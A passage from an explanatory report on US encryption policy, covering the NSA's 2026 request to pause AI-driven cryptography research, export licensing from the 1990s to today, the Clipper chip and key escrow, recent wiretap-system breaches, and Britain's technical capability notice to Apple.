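The companies may have had less say in the decision than their statement suggests. According to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the government was right to decide "who sees what when". The NSA is also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and let it see significant findings first. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements. A compulsory first look would resemble the system the Study Group rejected and confirm Davida's fear 45 years later.

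Clearances would also be a problem, because AI companies employ many foreign experts. One of Reuters' sources said the government could classify the work of some non-American cryptographers and then forbid them to read it.

The case for delay is stronger now than it was for most of the papers in 1981. The withheld findings are attacks on systems that people use every day, and security researchers routinely keep such flaws quiet while somebody repairs them, though usually with a deadline, often of about 90 days. Here the repair is a move to new cryptography, which will take much longer. Even if the two companies finish their own move in 2027 as planned, Britain's timetable gives the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. Keeping the findings secret until most users are safe would therefore take years.

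Such secrecy also prevents the usual tests. In July, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that nobody yet relied on. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) says that anyone could check the attack by running the code for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme and seeing whether it recovered the keys. Anthropic's attack on reduced AES, published at the same time, was harder to verify because it only made a very long calculation faster. Outsiders have neither code nor a proof for the December findings. They also can't tell whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and was using them, which Soghoian considers the central question.

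Critics doubt that the secret will last. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would freely do the research that Americans could not, and one of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. IBM and the NSA did keep differential cryptanalysis secret for about 16 years, but few people outside the secret agencies were looking for such attacks in 1974. In 2026 two companies separately found weaknesses while testing their models. They haven't disclosed whether the weaknesses were the same, but if so, a third laboratory could probably find them too.

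## Export licences for encryption software

Researchers could ignore the NSA's advice about a paper, but a company needed the government's permission to sell encryption abroad. This requirement gave the NSA influence over commercial encryption, including products sold within the United States. A much lighter version of the licensing system still operates.

### How encryption came to be a munition

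American export controls began as a wartime measure in 1917, when Congress let the President restrict trade with enemy countries. In 1949 Congress gave the executive broad peacetime power to decide which goods and technical information needed an export licence. According to the National Research Council, the 1949 Act largely exempted those decisions from public comment and court review.

By the 1990s, the US State Department was licensing arms exports under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which include the US Munitions List. The Commerce Department was licensing exports of dual-use goods under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which include the Commerce Control List. Encryption appeared on both lists, but the State Department's stricter rules governed most products.

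The Munitions List is for items that are "inherently military in character", whatever the buyer wants them for. Advanced ciphers reasonably fit that description until the 1970s, because few people outside armies, embassies and intelligence agencies used them. But the entry for ciphers covered any device or software that could keep information secret, so it applied to an office program with encrypted files as well as to a field radio. Officials also applied it to programs that contained no encryption but let users plug in their own, although the regulations did not mention such programs.

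The choice of list made a large difference to an exporter, as the National Research Council explained in 1996:

| | Munitions List | Commerce Control List |
|---|---|---|
| Department | State | Commerce |
| Approval before export | Always | Generally unnecessary |
| Grounds for refusal | Very general, such as the national interest | Specific, such as likely diversion to a banned country |
| Time limit for a decision | None | 120 days |
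| Equivalent foreign products | Officials may consider them | Officials must consider them |
| Court review | None | Yes |

### One application under the ITAR

Suppose that in 1995 an American company wrote a database program that encrypted files with a 56-bit key. Before selling it abroad, the company would ask the State Department which list covered it, a procedure called commodity jurisdiction. If the program went on the Commerce list, the government would review it only once. If it stayed on the Munitions List, the company would need a licence for each sale, or approval for a plan that named the products, countries and types of buyer. Its contracts would also have to bind foreign customers to the licence conditions, such as a ban on resale.

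The company would probably go to the NSA before applying for a licence. The agency offered to discuss products early and to sign confidentiality agreements. It would explain what the company had to change, but it would not promise a licence for an unfinished product, because the strength of encryption depends on how programmers implement it. The company would then apply to the State Department, and the NSA would advise on the risk to national security.

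The State Department could still refuse a licence for its own reasons. When an American bank wanted to send encryption to its branch in China, the department delayed the export because of China's human rights record, and a Swiss firm won the contract. The NSA sometimes got the blame for refusals it had nothing to do with.

Officials and companies gave the National Research Council different accounts of how long export licensing took. The NSA counted from the formal application and reported decisions within a few weeks. Companies also counted the months of negotiation beforehand. Government contacts told one firm that approval to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices would be a formality, but the firm was still waiting more than a year later.

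Officials and companies disagreed about refusals for a similar reason. Officials said they approved nearly all applications, but companies said they did not apply when officials had told them informally that a product would not be approved. The approval rate is therefore a poor measure of how strict the system was.

A company that was refused a licence might never learn why, because some reasons were classified and the law barred officials from giving them to anyone without a security clearance. No independent body heard appeals. Officials usually let American-owned firms abroad and foreign banks buy stronger encryption, but the regulations did not mention this practice, so a seller could not be sure that a particular customer qualified. Several companies criticised the system to the Council only in confidence, because they feared that open criticism would hurt their next application.

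### The 1992 deal and the two browsers

The clearest route to approval came from a 1992 agreement with the Software Publishers Association, an industry group. Mass-market software could move to the Commerce list automatically if it used one of two ciphers, RC2 or RC4, with a 40-bit key. The software had to prevent users from changing the encryption, and any public-key method for exchanging keys could use numbers of at most 512 bits.

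The State Department tested the encryption by sending the company some data and a random key. The company encrypted the data with its product and returned the result. If the result matched the known answer, the product qualified. The test showed only that the product used the approved cipher correctly.

The department published these conditions in its own newsletter, not in the Federal Register, so it could change them without asking for public comment. The National Research Council found no analysis behind the choice of 40 bits and thought the limit was probably a political compromise.

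Netscape, which made the most popular web browser of the mid-1990s, responded by producing two versions. The boxed version, sold in the United States and Canada, could use 128-bit keys. The version anyone could download from the internet had export-grade encryption, which Netscape had weakened to meet the export rules. Its keys had only 40 secret bits. In an early version of Netscape's security protocol, the software did this by creating a 128-bit key and sending 88 of the bits unencrypted.

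Netscape could not easily offer the stronger version online because it was unclear whether an American who put a program on an American computer had exported it if a foreigner downloaded it. The Council found no formal answer. In a 1994 letter to one lawyer, the State Department suggested two precautions. The company could accept only connections from the United States and Canada, or it could keep the program in a file whose name changed every few minutes and display the current name beside a warning that foreigners must not use it. The letter did not bind the department in other cases.

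Most Americans chose the convenient download and so got weak encryption, although no law limited the encryption they could use within the United States. Even a customer with the 128-bit browser got only 40-bit protection when connecting to a server that had the export version. In the summer of 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, decrypted an order sent through Netscape's 40-bit system after searching for the key for eight days on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers.

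Writing a separate version for export cost Netscape and other companies relatively little, but marketing, supporting and maintaining two versions for years cost much more. American technology companies also made about half their sales abroad, so many sold a single product with weak encryption everywhere. The National Research Council concluded that the export rules had weakened encryption in many products sold inside the United States.

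### The case for the controls

Intelligence officials accepted that encryption would spread and that they would read less foreign traffic in the long run, but they wanted to delay the loss. Much of the traffic they intercepted in the mid-1990s was unencrypted. Each year that ordinary software still came with weak encryption, or none, they could go on reading such messages with little effort.

American companies were well placed to cause such a delay. They accounted for more than half of world sales of information technology, and a 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption. Critics cited a survey by Trusted Information Systems, a security company, which had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide. But most people use whatever encryption is built into the software they already have, rather than installing a separate program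 and learning to use it. A strong program abroad would hardly matter to an intelligence agency unless it was widely used.

Some of the products in the survey also offered poor protection. The National Research Council looked at brochures and manuals for foreign products and found a British one that accepted a one-character key and an Israeli one with a "super-password" supplied by the maker. American security products were not necessarily better, but a count of products exaggerated how much strong encryption was available.

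President Clinton added an argument about secrecy when he moved most encryption to the Commerce list in November 1996. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) quotes his finding that exports could do harm even where similar foreign products were available, and that courts could not examine the matter without exposing classified information. The secrecy argument is plausible, because officials trying to prove that a foreign product was weak might have had to reveal that the NSA could break it.

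The controls also helped the police, who could not decipher encrypted calls or files even with a court order. The FBI told the National Research Council in writing that the controls "may well have slowed" the spread of encryption inside the United States. Congress had passed no law to restrict encryption at home, so lawmakers had never approved this effect of export licensing.

The Council agreed that the controls had slowed the spread of encryption abroad, although it thought many foreigners weren't interested in encryption yet. It pointed out that major powers designed their own ciphers, so limits on American products could not reach them. The delay therefore mainly affected smaller governments, companies and criminals who relied on commercial software.

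Thirteen of the 16 members of the Council's committee had security clearances and examined secret evidence that might have strengthened the government's case. They concluded that people could reasonably debate encryption policy without classified material. The committee expected strong encryption to spread whatever the government did, because export controls could slow products but not stop knowledge from spreading. It recommended making 56-bit DES products easy to export.

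### The retreat from 1996 to 2000

The move to the Commerce Department took effect on 30 December 1996. The State Department's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) kept military encryption on the Munitions List and made clear that the government was not decontrolling the rest. Mass-market software with 40-bit keys could be reviewed in seven days. For two years, companies could also export 56-bit products if they promised to develop products with key recovery, which would let officials read encrypted data, and followed a plan that the government checked every six months. Anything stronger generally needed a licence unless it already had key recovery.

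Exporters of encryption software did not get all the usual advantages of the Commerce list. The President had exempted encryption from the rules requiring officials to consider equivalent foreign products, so a company could not use those rules to argue that its customers would buy elsewhere. The Justice Department also joined the agencies reviewing licence applications.

Two years later, the government stopped requiring the promise about key recovery. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998) let companies export most 56-bit products, after one technical review, to any country except Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. It also let them send products with keys of any length to foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and to insurers, hospitals and online shops in approved countries. When the rule took effect on 31 December 1998, customers were already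 learning that DES, a 56-bit cipher, was too weak, because the Electronic Frontier Foundation's machine had broken it five months earlier.

The next change, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), was much larger. From 14 January 2000, it let companies sell encryption of any key length to private buyers in all but the same seven countries. Companies still had to submit a product for technical review, but they could start exporting it after 30 days unless the bureau objected. They could also lengthen the key in a product that had already passed by sending a letter certifying that they had changed nothing else in its encryption.

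Key length, which had dominated the dispute for years, now hardly mattered for private buyers, and officials paid more attention to who the customer was. Sales to foreign governments required a licence unless the product was "retail", which the bureau judged by sales volume, distribution method and how much support buyers needed. After a review, mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits were no longer subject to the special encryption controls.

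The rules for public source code changed even more. Programmers could now post it online without a review if they sent the government a copy or the web address by the time it went up. They did not have to screen the people who downloaded it. This was a practical concession to open-source software, which volunteers in many countries write together, and it came while courts were considering whether the old rules violated free speech.

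The bureau said the purpose of review was to put products in the right category, "not to delay or deny a proposed transaction". A company that disagreed with its product's category could appeal.

### The rules in force today

In June 2010 the Commerce Department's bureau, now called the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), ended the 30-day wait for most products (Federal Register, 2010). Companies could classify these products themselves and report them once a year. The current regulation, BIS's *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)*, keeps this system and requires the 30-day review only for more sensitive items.

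A company with an ordinary business product classifies the product itself, starts exporting, and reports it once, by 1 February of the following year. BIS's *Export Administration Regulations* (2021) abolished this report for most mass-market products.

The 2021 rule also ended the email notice requirement for public source code, except for code that uses non-standard cryptography. Such cryptography generally means a secret or unpublished method, so this is the code that outsiders are least likely to have examined. The trade-law firm Barnes Richardson reported that BIS expected the change to eliminate about 80 percent of the notices it received for public encryption software.

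Products that need the 30-day review include:

- fast network equipment of the kind that telephone companies and large businesses use;
- source code that is not public;
- encryption designed for a government customer;
- toolkits that other companies build into their products;
- tools for breaking encryption or attacking networks.

The company fills in a technical questionnaire and can generally export after 30 days if BIS has not objected. BIS can pause the 30-day period while it waits for information, and it can ask for more at any time, including after the 30 days. Some sales still need a licence, particularly those of sensitive products to governments outside a list of mostly allied countries. Embargoed countries are excluded.

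### What the government learns and what firms pay

Every classification request and report also goes to the encryption request coordinator at Fort Meade, Maryland, where the NSA has its headquarters. The agency therefore still regularly receives information about commercial encryption, but it learns far more about some products than others.

The yearly report is a spreadsheet with 12 columns, listed in BIS's *Annual self-classification*. They include the product's name, model number, maker and type, a contact at the company, and whether any encryption components came from abroad. They do not include the cipher or key length, so an official at Fort Meade can learn from the report that a product exists and whom to call about it, but not how well it protects data.

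Officials learn much more from the 30-day review, because they see technical details before the product reaches some of its foreign customers. For certain products, including fast network equipment and forensic tools, companies must also file sales reports twice a year. But a review can reduce the government's knowledge of encryption if it drives customers to foreign products. In the 1990s the National Research Council noted that American companies were more likely than foreign ones to show the government their source code, because they wanted licences. It warned that if foreign competitors replaced them, the government would know less about the encryption in use around the world.

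For most firms, the direct burden now looks small. In 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration estimated that exporters together spent 692 hours a year on one of its two main sets of encryption paperwork. That figure covers filling in forms but leaves out the cost of lawyers, the time spent working out which category applies, and sales lost while a company waits.

The present rules also limit the waiting. A company can ship most sensitive products to customers in the listed countries as soon as it files its request, so the 30-day wait mainly delays sales elsewhere. A patch or upgrade needs a new review only if it changes the encryption or another feature that affects the product's category. Resellers can usually rely on the maker's classification. A small firm with an unusual cipher or a network-testing tool bears a larger burden than a big company that sells standard software.

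### The dispute over intrusion software

Security researchers faced a similar problem with tools for breaking into computers. The United States coordinates many of its export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 member states agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods and apply them through their own laws. In December 2013 the members added products connected with "intrusion software" to the lists. They were responding to companies that sold spyware to governments, some of which had used it against journalists and dissidents.

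The members defined intrusion software as software that evades a computer's defences and then takes or alters data, or makes a program run instructions from outside. They placed export controls on the systems for creating, delivering and operating this software, and on the technology for developing it, but not on the software itself. They wanted the controls to cover spyware companies but not their victims, who might carry a copy of the spyware across a border on a phone.

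It also affected researchers. To persuade a software maker that a flaw is serious, a researcher often has to show how an attacker could use it, and that demonstration could count as technology for developing intrusion software. Companies that test their clients' networks use many of the same tools as intruders.

In May 2015 BIS published a draft rule that would have required a licence to export these items to any country except Canada. BIS would normally have refused licences for products that could exploit flaws unknown to the software's maker. The rule would also have applied inside the United States, where releasing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as a "deemed export". A company might have needed a licence before an American engineer could explain an attack to a foreign colleague in the same office.

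BIS received nearly 300 comments on the draft, which would have required a government review before a person who found a flaw could share it with someone who could fix it. Many came from security companies and researchers who feared that attackers, who would not apply for licences, would use the flaw while they waited for one. Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences.

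BIS did not adopt the draft. American officials went back to the other Wassenaar members, who agreed in December 2017 to exempt technology people exchange to report flaws or respond to attacks. In October 2021 BIS issued a narrower rule, which took effect in March 2022. It lets companies export the remaining controlled tools to most customers without a licence. They still need one for most sales to governments in countries such as China and Russia, and for some sales to private buyers there. They also need one if they know, or have reason to know, that somebody will use the tool on a computer without its owner's permission.

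The 2021 exemption requires no advance review or regular reports. But many network-testing tools also contain encryption, so their makers may still have to send BIS a classification request and wait 30 days before exporting to customers outside the listed countries.

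## The Clipper chip and key escrow

Export licences could not stop an American company from selling strong encryption to Americans. In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt ordinary telephone calls with DES, and the FBI feared that wiretaps would stop producing evidence. On 16 April 1993 the White House proposed an alternative, the Clipper chip, which used a cipher much stronger than DES but let investigators with legal authority decrypt the calls. AT&T agreed to use Clipper in its device.

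The scheme was voluntary. In a statement that EFF reprinted, the administration said it would not propose a law limiting encryption, because key escrow might become "the easiest and most available privacy protection" without such a law. The plan could work only if Clipper sold so well that criminals used it simply because it came with the telephone.

### How an agent would decrypt a call

Blaze's *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* explains that the Clipper chip was designed to replace a standard DES chip without other changes to the product. It ran Skipjack, a secret NSA cipher with an 80-bit key. Each chip also contained an identification number, a "family key" used by law enforcement, and its own "unit key". Tamper-resistant packaging was meant to stop the owner from reading or changing any of this.

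Two agencies, NIST and an office of the Treasury, would each hold one component of every unit key. If *U* is the unit key and *R* is a random number of the same length, one agency held *R* and the other held *U* ⊕ *R*. Combining the two gives

*R* ⊕ (*U* ⊕ *R*) = *U*.

Either component alone looks random and reveals nothing about *U*. Cutting the 80-bit key in half would have been much less safe, because each agency would have had only 40 bits left to guess.

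Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993), in *SKIPJACK Review*, describe how the access system worked:

1. Two telephones agree on a fresh 80-bit session key for the call.
2. The chip encrypts the session key with its unit key, adds its identification number and a checksum, and encrypts the whole package with the family key. The result is the law enforcement access field, which the chip sends at the start of the call.
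3. An agent with a warrant records the call and puts the access field through a special decoder, which uses the family key to recover the identification number and the encrypted session key.
4. The agent sends the identification number to the two agencies, and each returns its component of the unit key.
5. The agent combines the components, uses the unit key to decrypt the session key, and then decrypts the call.

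The unit key stayed the same for the life of the chip, so an agent who obtained it to decrypt one month's calls could also decrypt any other recorded call from that telephone. Only rules and the design of the decoder could limit the agent to the period in the warrant.

### The outside review of Skipjack

Because Skipjack was secret, buyers had to trust that it was strong. The White House promised to show it to respected outside experts who would report publicly. NIST invited eleven, on the condition that they obtain security clearances and not reveal how the cipher worked. Six declined, and the five who accepted included Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, and Walter Tuchman, who had led the IBM team behind DES.

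The panel met from 21 to 23 June 1993 at a research centre that did classified work. Skipjack's designer explained the whole cipher and the reason for each feature, and the head of the NSA's evaluation team described the agency's attempts to break it. The panel then divided up the work, met again in July and published an interim report on 28 July. Denning ran tests on a Cray supercomputer at the NSA. The agency's staff helped program the tests, and Denning also took suggestions from Martin Hellman.

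Brickell and colleagues concluded that nobody would break Skipjack by brute force for 30 to 40 years. Its key was 24 bits longer than that of DES, so if the cost of computing halved every 18 months, it would take 24 × 1.5 = 36 years for breaking Skipjack to cost as little as breaking DES did in 1993. They also concluded that there was no significant risk of a shortcut attack and that the cipher would be just as strong if its design were public.

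The second conclusion relied heavily on what the NSA told the panel. The panel acknowledged that an evaluation as large as the NSA's would have taken many man-years, so it had concentrated on reviewing the agency's design and testing process. It also ran its own tests to check, among other things, that Skipjack's output looked random and that the cipher resisted differential cryptanalysis.

The third conclusion raised the question of why the cipher was secret. According to the panel, publishing it would expose classified design techniques and let people build devices that worked with Clipper telephones but lacked a proper access field. Secrecy therefore protected the government's codes and its access to calls, but was not needed to protect callers.

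The NSA published Skipjack in June 1998, which let other cryptographers test it. Within about a week, *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR in 2^20 time using 2^9 chosen plaintexts* (Biham, Biryukov and colleagues, 1998) broke a version that lacked three of the cipher's 320 XOR operations (the ⊕ in the formulas above). The attack needed only 512 chosen messages and about a million steps. Cryptographers later found an attack on 31 of Skipjack's 32 rounds, but not a practical one on all 32. The panel had been right about Skipjack, although the cipher had a smaller security margin than "no significant risk" suggests.

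The larger gap was the lack of a judgement on the system as a whole. The NSA briefed the panel on the access field and the generation of keys, but the escrow system was still being designed, so the panel deferred that judgement to a final report, which apparently never appeared. A year later, a weakness in the access field embarrassed the government.

### Blaze's attack on the checksum

Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, tested a prototype of Tessera, a plug-in computer card that used the same escrow system. He published the results in 1994 in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*.

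The 128-bit access field held the 32-bit identification number, the 80-bit encrypted session key and a 16-bit checksum. A receiving chip would decrypt a message only if it came with a valid access field. But the receiving chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could check only whether the checksum was right for that session, not whether the 80-bit part contained the session key.

A 16-bit checksum has 2^16 = 65,536 possible values, so a random 128-bit number will pass the test about once in 65,536 tries. A sender could keep making up access fields and testing them on his own card until one passed. Each test took Blaze's card about 38 thousandths of a second, so the average search took

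65,536 × 0.038 seconds ≈ 42 minutes.

The receiver's chip would then accept the false field and decrypt normally. An agent who intercepted the message would find a meaningless identification number and session key, and the two agencies would have nothing useful to give him. Two people who were both willing to cheat did not need the search, since they could alter their software to not send the field.

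Blaze had shown that people could use the government's strong cipher without giving the government access, which the escrow system was meant to prevent. He had not broken Skipjack, stolen anyone's unit key or found a way to read other people's messages.

NIST (1994) replied that its researchers had known about the weakness and accepted it, because only a user "willing to invest substantial time and trouble" could exploit it. This was a reasonable answer for telephones. Few callers would wait 42 minutes for a connection, and AT&T pointed out that its telephone, unlike the Tessera card, did not let the user handle the access field. The answer was much weaker for email, because a computer can search while its owner does something else, and 60 cards working together would need less than a minute on average. A longer checksum would have made the search impractical, but it would not have stopped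 a user from encrypting a message with another cipher before giving it to the chip.

Frankel and Yung, in *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited*, found attacks on Clipper and on several rival escrow designs, including a software-only design.

### Few people bought it

The government made Clipper's escrow system a federal standard in February 1994, although nearly all of the more than 300 public comments opposed it. AT&T's telephone device cost over $1,000. The company sold roughly 17,000 with the Clipper chip, about half of them to the FBI, which was trying to create a market. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a telephone whose keys the American government held, and American companies could get other encryption that didn't require a secret cipher or special hardware.

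Clipper had so few private users that it could not have helped many investigations, even if the access field had worked perfectly. In July 1994, Vice President Al Gore wrote to Representative Maria Cantwell that the administration would consider other forms of key escrow for computers, in which the ciphers would be public and private companies would hold the keys.

### Key recovery as a condition of export

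Companies still needed the government's permission to export encryption. When the government offered in October 1996 to allow 56-bit exports in return for key recovery, IBM and ten other companies, including Apple, formed an alliance to develop key-recovery technology.

Key recovery could be done in software, without a chip or a government database of unit keys. A program could encrypt each session key with the public key of a "recovery agent", usually a company, and attach the result to the message. Investigators would take the attachment to the agent, which would decrypt the session key. Under the government's criteria, investigators had to be able to obtain the key without the user's knowledge, and agents were expected to respond within two hours.

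Customers also had a use for spare keys to stored files, because a company could lose years of records if an employee forgot a password or left. A company rarely needed to recover the key to a telephone call, since it could ask the people who were on the line. The police wanted access to calls and messages in transit as well, so their requirements went well beyond what most businesses would have paid for.

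Lotus, the IBM subsidiary that made the email and document-sharing program Notes, had already made a different bargain. The international version of Notes was limited to 40-bit keys. In January 1996, Lotus announced that it could export 64-bit keys because the program would encrypt 24 bits of each key with an NSA public key and attach them to the message. The NSA could decrypt those bits and search for the other 40, while anyone else had to search for all 64, a task 2^24 (nearly 17 million) times as large. A machine that tested 92 billion keys a second, like EFF's 1998 machine, would need at most 12 seconds to search for 40 bits and more than six years to try every 64-bit key.

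The design made Notes safer against ordinary criminals than the 40-bit version, but it left out Clipper's main protection, the escrow agents. The NSA did not have to ask one for a key, so no outside agency could check whether it had a warrant. Anyone who stole the matching private key would have had the same advantage over every international customer. Lotus had announced the arrangement, but many customers missed it. In 1997 the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* reported that Swedish members of parliament and tax officials used Notes and had not known about the NSA's share of the key.

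Most companies never built key recovery into ordinary products, and the government dropped the condition at the end of 1998.

### The specialists' case and the replies

In May 1997 eleven cryptographers and security researchers, including Blaze, Diffie and Rivest, published *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*. They doubted that escrow could be run securely for everyone at the speed the police wanted, though they did not claim it was mathematically impossible.

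Part of the argument concerned forward secrecy, which prevents a thief who breaks in later from reading old messages. A well-designed system can provide it by making a new key for each conversation and destroying that key afterwards. Key recovery removes this protection because somebody must keep the means to rebuild the old keys. Whoever holds that means also becomes an attractive target, since one bribed employee or one intrusion could expose many people.

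"The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption" also predicted that a national or worldwide system would involve thousands of products and recovery agents, tens of thousands of police agencies, and hundreds of billions of session keys. An agent would have two hours to check that a distant police force was genuine, that its order was valid, and which key the order covered. Clipper was much smaller, with one cipher, one government and two escrow agents, and Blaze had still found a serious flaw in it.

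*Keys Under Doormats*, published in July 2015 by most of the same authors and several others, came after the FBI and the British government had again asked for access. It argued that the risk had grown because people now kept much more of their lives on connected devices. It also raised the question of which governments would have access. If an American company builds a way in for the FBI, China can demand to use it as a condition of selling there. The company must then either refuse and risk losing the market or help a government that may use the access against dissidents.

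Denning was Clipper's best-known academic defender. She argued that Clipper should be judged by how much risk it added, and that it added little, because a thief would need key components from two separate agencies, as well as the family key and a recording of the call. She weighed this risk against the loss of wiretaps, which courts had authorised in serious cases such as organised crime. She also thought that many criminals would use whatever encryption came with their equipment, so Clipper might still be useful even if a determined person could avoid it.

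That last argument is strong, and the export controls had relied on something similar. But it requires escrow to be the default, which Clipper never became. Denning also tested the claim about crime in 1997, when she and William Baugh, a former assistant director of the FBI, collected cases in which investigators had encountered encryption. They estimated that there were at least 500 a year worldwide and that the number was growing quickly, but found that investigators had usually got their evidence in some other way. Denning became less certain that the government needed key recovery.

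Law enforcement officials have generally doubted the specialists' claim that the technical problem can't be solved. James Comey, then FBI director, told the Senate in July 2015 that he was not sure technology companies had really tried. His successors' main evidence of harm turned out to be unreliable. The FBI had reported that in 2017 it could not open nearly 7,800 phones that it had legal authority to search. In 2018 it admitted that it had counted many of them more than once, and *The Washington Post* put the true number between 1,000 and 2,000. That is still a lot of phones, but the figure doesn't measure how many cases failed because a phone stayed locked.

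In 2018 two technical directors at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, made a more specific argument. They suggested that a messaging company could secretly add an investigator to a conversation. This would leave the cipher unchanged, but the company would have to stop its app from showing users who was really in the conversation. The directors expected the details of any such scheme to become public and did not think criminals would simply switch services (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*).

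### Intruders in the wiretap systems

Built-in access to telephone networks offers a partial test of these arguments. Since the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994, American telephone companies have had to design their networks so that investigators with a court order can intercept calls. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders used similar functions in Vodafone's Greek network to tap about 100 telephones, including the prime minister's. *Keys Under Doormats* cited the case as a warning.

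In 2024, American investigators found that Salt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers, had entered the networks of several American telephone companies. That November, the FBI and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, jointly confirmed that the hackers had stolen customers' call records, compromised the private communications of a small number of people, and copied information subject to court-ordered requests. Tucker (2024) reported that the White House had confirmed nine American victims by late December.

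A senior FBI official quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) described the CALEA wiretap systems as one of several targets. At two of the companies, the hackers had explored other parts of the network before moving to the wiretap systems, so these were not necessarily how they got in. They would probably have obtained call records and some conversations without them. But they could also learn from those systems whom the United States was watching, which made the systems the kind of concentrated target that the 1997 report had warned about.

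The intrusion is weaker evidence against a system like Clipper. Telephone companies could intercept ordinary calls because the calls were unencrypted inside their networks. If callers had used Clipper, the hackers would also have needed their unit keys, so escrowed encryption would have protected callers better than no encryption. Encryption without escrow would have protected them at least as well, and there would have been no escrowed unit keys to steal. In December 2024 CISA advised people at high risk to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging, in which the company carrying the messages has no key. The FBI recommended "responsibly managed" encryption, its term for encryption that a company can still unlock for a court.

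In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) required telephone companies to secure their networks against unlawful interception. According to tlp.law's *FCC Releases Adopted Order on Reconsideration Rescinding the CALEA Declaratory Ruling* (2025), the ruling suggested that a company with poor security might be breaking the law. The FCC (2025) withdrew the ruling that November after deciding it had misread the Act.

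In February 2026 the FBI began investigating a breach of one of its own unclassified systems, which stored data on whom its surveillance targets were calling. Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026) reported that the intruders had probably seen the targets' numbers. They got in through a third party, and a suspected link to China remained unconfirmed. No encryption keys were involved, as far as is publicly known, but the case makes it harder to assume that a government can keep a valuable database safe.

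### Britain's order to Apple

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the Home Secretary give a company a "technical capability notice". *The Ticker Tape* (Keenan and Basri, 2026) explains that the notice obliges the company to maintain the ability to carry out later warrants but does not itself authorise surveillance. This obligation can include being able to remove encryption that the company has applied. The company may not reveal the notice without permission.

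Early in 2025, *The Washington Post* reported that Apple had received such a notice. It concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that keeps the keys to most of a user's iCloud data on the user's devices, so Apple cannot read the data even with a warrant. The notice reportedly required access to the data of users anywhere in the world. Apple challenged the notice in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal and stopped offering the setting in Britain.

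The American government objected to a foreign order that covered Americans' data. The 2015 report had predicted much this kind of conflict between governments. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the order. But the *Financial Times* reported on 1 October that Britain had issued another in September. The new order covered only British users, according to *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026). The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026.

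For almost two years the British government refused to confirm that any notice existed. On 19 November 2026 the tribunal's judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), rejected the government's argument that confirmation would damage national security, and confirmed that Apple had received a notice. They have not yet decided whether the notice is lawful. A full hearing is planned for the first half of 2027, and Keenan and Basri expect the tribunal to hear crucial parts of it in private.

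After the ruling, a government spokesperson compared iCloud to a home, parcel or car, which the police can search with a judge's permission. The spokesperson added that the government never has direct access to a company's systems, and that the notice only requires Apple to keep providing the help it has given for years. This fairly answers the fear of unlimited government access, but not the specialists' main objection that a company able to decrypt data for a judge can also lose that data to an intruder or a dishonest employee.

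The change has not led to any known theft of British users' data. People in Britain who had not turned the setting on before Apple withdrew it still cannot use it, so law-abiding customers have lost a protection that Apple offers elsewhere. A criminal can still encrypt files with another program before uploading them, just as a Clipper user could have encrypted a message before it reached the chip.

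## The lawsuits over encryption source code as speech

The encryption export rules also applied to people who weren't selling anything. A mathematician who wanted to post a cipher on the internet needed a licence, because foreigners could read it. In the mid-1990s three Americans, Philip Karn, Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger, sued the government, arguing that source code was speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution.

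### Prior restraint and Freedman's safeguards

A prior restraint is a government ban or permit requirement that applies before speech takes place. American courts distrust prior restraints more than punishment after the speech. A newspaper that expects a libel suit can still publish and defend itself later, but a writer who needs a permit must stay silent until an official grants it. Patel (1996), in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, quotes the Supreme Court's view that the threat of punishment "chills" speech while a prior restraint "freezes" it. The government cannot always justify a prior restraint by appealing to national security. In 1971 it made that argument against publication of the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, but the Supreme Court let two newspapers publish them.

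Some permit systems for speech are lawful. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a Baltimore cinema owner who had shown a film without submitting it to the state's censors, although they would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction and set three conditions for these systems. Officials may hold back speech only for a short, fixed time, so they cannot block it by failing to act. A court must be able to review the decision promptly. The government, not the speaker, must go to court and prove that the speech can be banned.

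### PGP and the printed book

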